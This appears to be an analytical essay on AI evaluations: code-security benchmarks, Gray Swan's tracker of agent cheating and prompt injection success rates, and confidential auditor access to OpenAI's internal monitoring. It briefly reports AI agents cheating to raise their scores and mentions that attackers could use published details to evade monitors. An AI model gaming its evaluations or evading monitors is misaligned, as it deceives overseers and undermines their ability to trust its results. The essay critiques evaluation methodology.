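| Tasks | Code in four languages, covering four weaknesses | Writing, auditing and modifying code, in over 2,800 trials | 17 benchmarks, including 25 scenarios on cheating |
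| Prompts | Standardised conditions for every model | English prompts in which users claim different identities | Up to 15 attacks in the prompt injection test |
| Outputs | Pass rates for 18 models | About 460,000 lines of code, with flaw counts and refusal rates | Rates of cheating and of successful attacks by model |
| Commercial interest | Sells code scanning | Sells AI evaluation and government technology services | AI safety startup that developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia |

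Pass rates and line counts aren't enough for another team to repeat any of these tests.

In July, Veracode (2026) reported an average security pass rate of 56% for generated code. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* gives an October average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest rate at 73%. Part of the six-point rise could come from the choice of models, since the July report added 11 models and the October one covered 18. Running the October tests on the July models would show how much.

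The July edition of Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) used 80 tasks. If the October edition used the same number, a score of 73% has an interval of about ±10 points, and the lead over GPT-5.5's 68% is four tasks. Most of the average gain came from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in visitors' browsers. Models made no similar progress on log injection. Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same weakness in nearly all working code for CWEval's log tasks, which gives Veracode's log injection result some independent support, although they didn't rerun Veracode's test.

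Veracode's co-founder argues that a mid-tier model with Veracode scanning is better than a frontier model with no verification. That may be true, but the comparison gives the scanner to only one of the models. A fair test would also include the frontier model with scanning, and the mid-tier model with a competitor's scanner.

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* describes how the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 on its internal platform. One task was to build an internal admin console, either for a generic user or for a US government agency. Three of the Chinese models produced more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more. Claude Opus 4.6 produced more secure code under the same conditions.

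A count of flaws can rise because a program is longer. If the models gave the government agency a console with twice as many features, we'd expect more flaws even if they wrote each line just as carefully. Another team would need both sets of programs to check this. It would also want to try other pairs of users, such as a bank and a hospital, to see whether the US government connection matters or whether the code changes for any specific customer.

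Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and says they don't show backdoors or deliberate insertion of flaws. It still recommends that the US government block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in federal systems and critical infrastructure. The results on flaws don't support a rule based on nationality very well, because Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, and only one of the five was American. The evidence about refusals is stronger, since the Chinese models refused between 8% and 80% of politically sensitive tasks, compared with 2% for Claude.

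Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures, among other things, how often agents cheat to get a better score. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%, according to iAfrica. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. But Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, about what it would be if the model always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24, so its difference from Astra could depend on a single scenario.

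In the tracker's prompt injection test, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack were equally likely to work, the success rates per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%.

Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's poor result suggests that its partnership with Gray Swan didn't lead to favourable treatment, though it doesn't show how Gray Swan chose the benchmarks. The transcripts would let others check individual verdicts. METR's finding about cheating concerned GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on different tasks, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the tracker.

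### Confidential access and public evidence

Outsiders can check many claims about what happens inside a company only if they have confidential access. METR and Redwood could estimate the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring because they could read its code. If they had insisted on publishing everything, OpenAI would probably have refused, and publication might have helped attackers avoid the monitors. Developers also worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to competitors.

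The public, however, has to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence. In October, METR reported that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, largely because of AI's contribution to research. As thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that "most informed" METR's conclusions about risk. METR can't point sceptics to those findings. A developer can also decline to invite a critical evaluator back, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks them to be.

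Public evidence, such as the contracts that OpenZeppelin used to dispute entries in EVMbench, doesn't require that trust. But if only public evidence counted, outsiders would mostly test released models. They would learn nothing about unreleased models or internal monitoring, where some of the most serious failures of 2026 began.

A developer can also show confidential evidence to somebody it didn't choose. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Anthropic declined, saying that publishing the redacted material could help other developers work faster. In Byrne (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the chair accepted this as a reason not to publish the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is sound, because Anthropic had objected to publication and he was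 no longer asking for that. The committee would still need technical advisers to use the report well, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary. State legislators have also addressed audits of developers, in Illinois's SB 315, and the registration of auditors, in California's AB 1405.

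The value of a compulsory audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who compared OpenAI's conduct with its Preparedness Framework could have checked whether the company had the safeguards it had promised for GPT-5.3-Codex. But SB 53 allows a developer to promise very little, and such a developer would easily pass the same kind of audit. Registration can help people identify auditors and complain about bad ones, but auditors also need access to internal records, and the public needs to see more than a statement that the developer passed.
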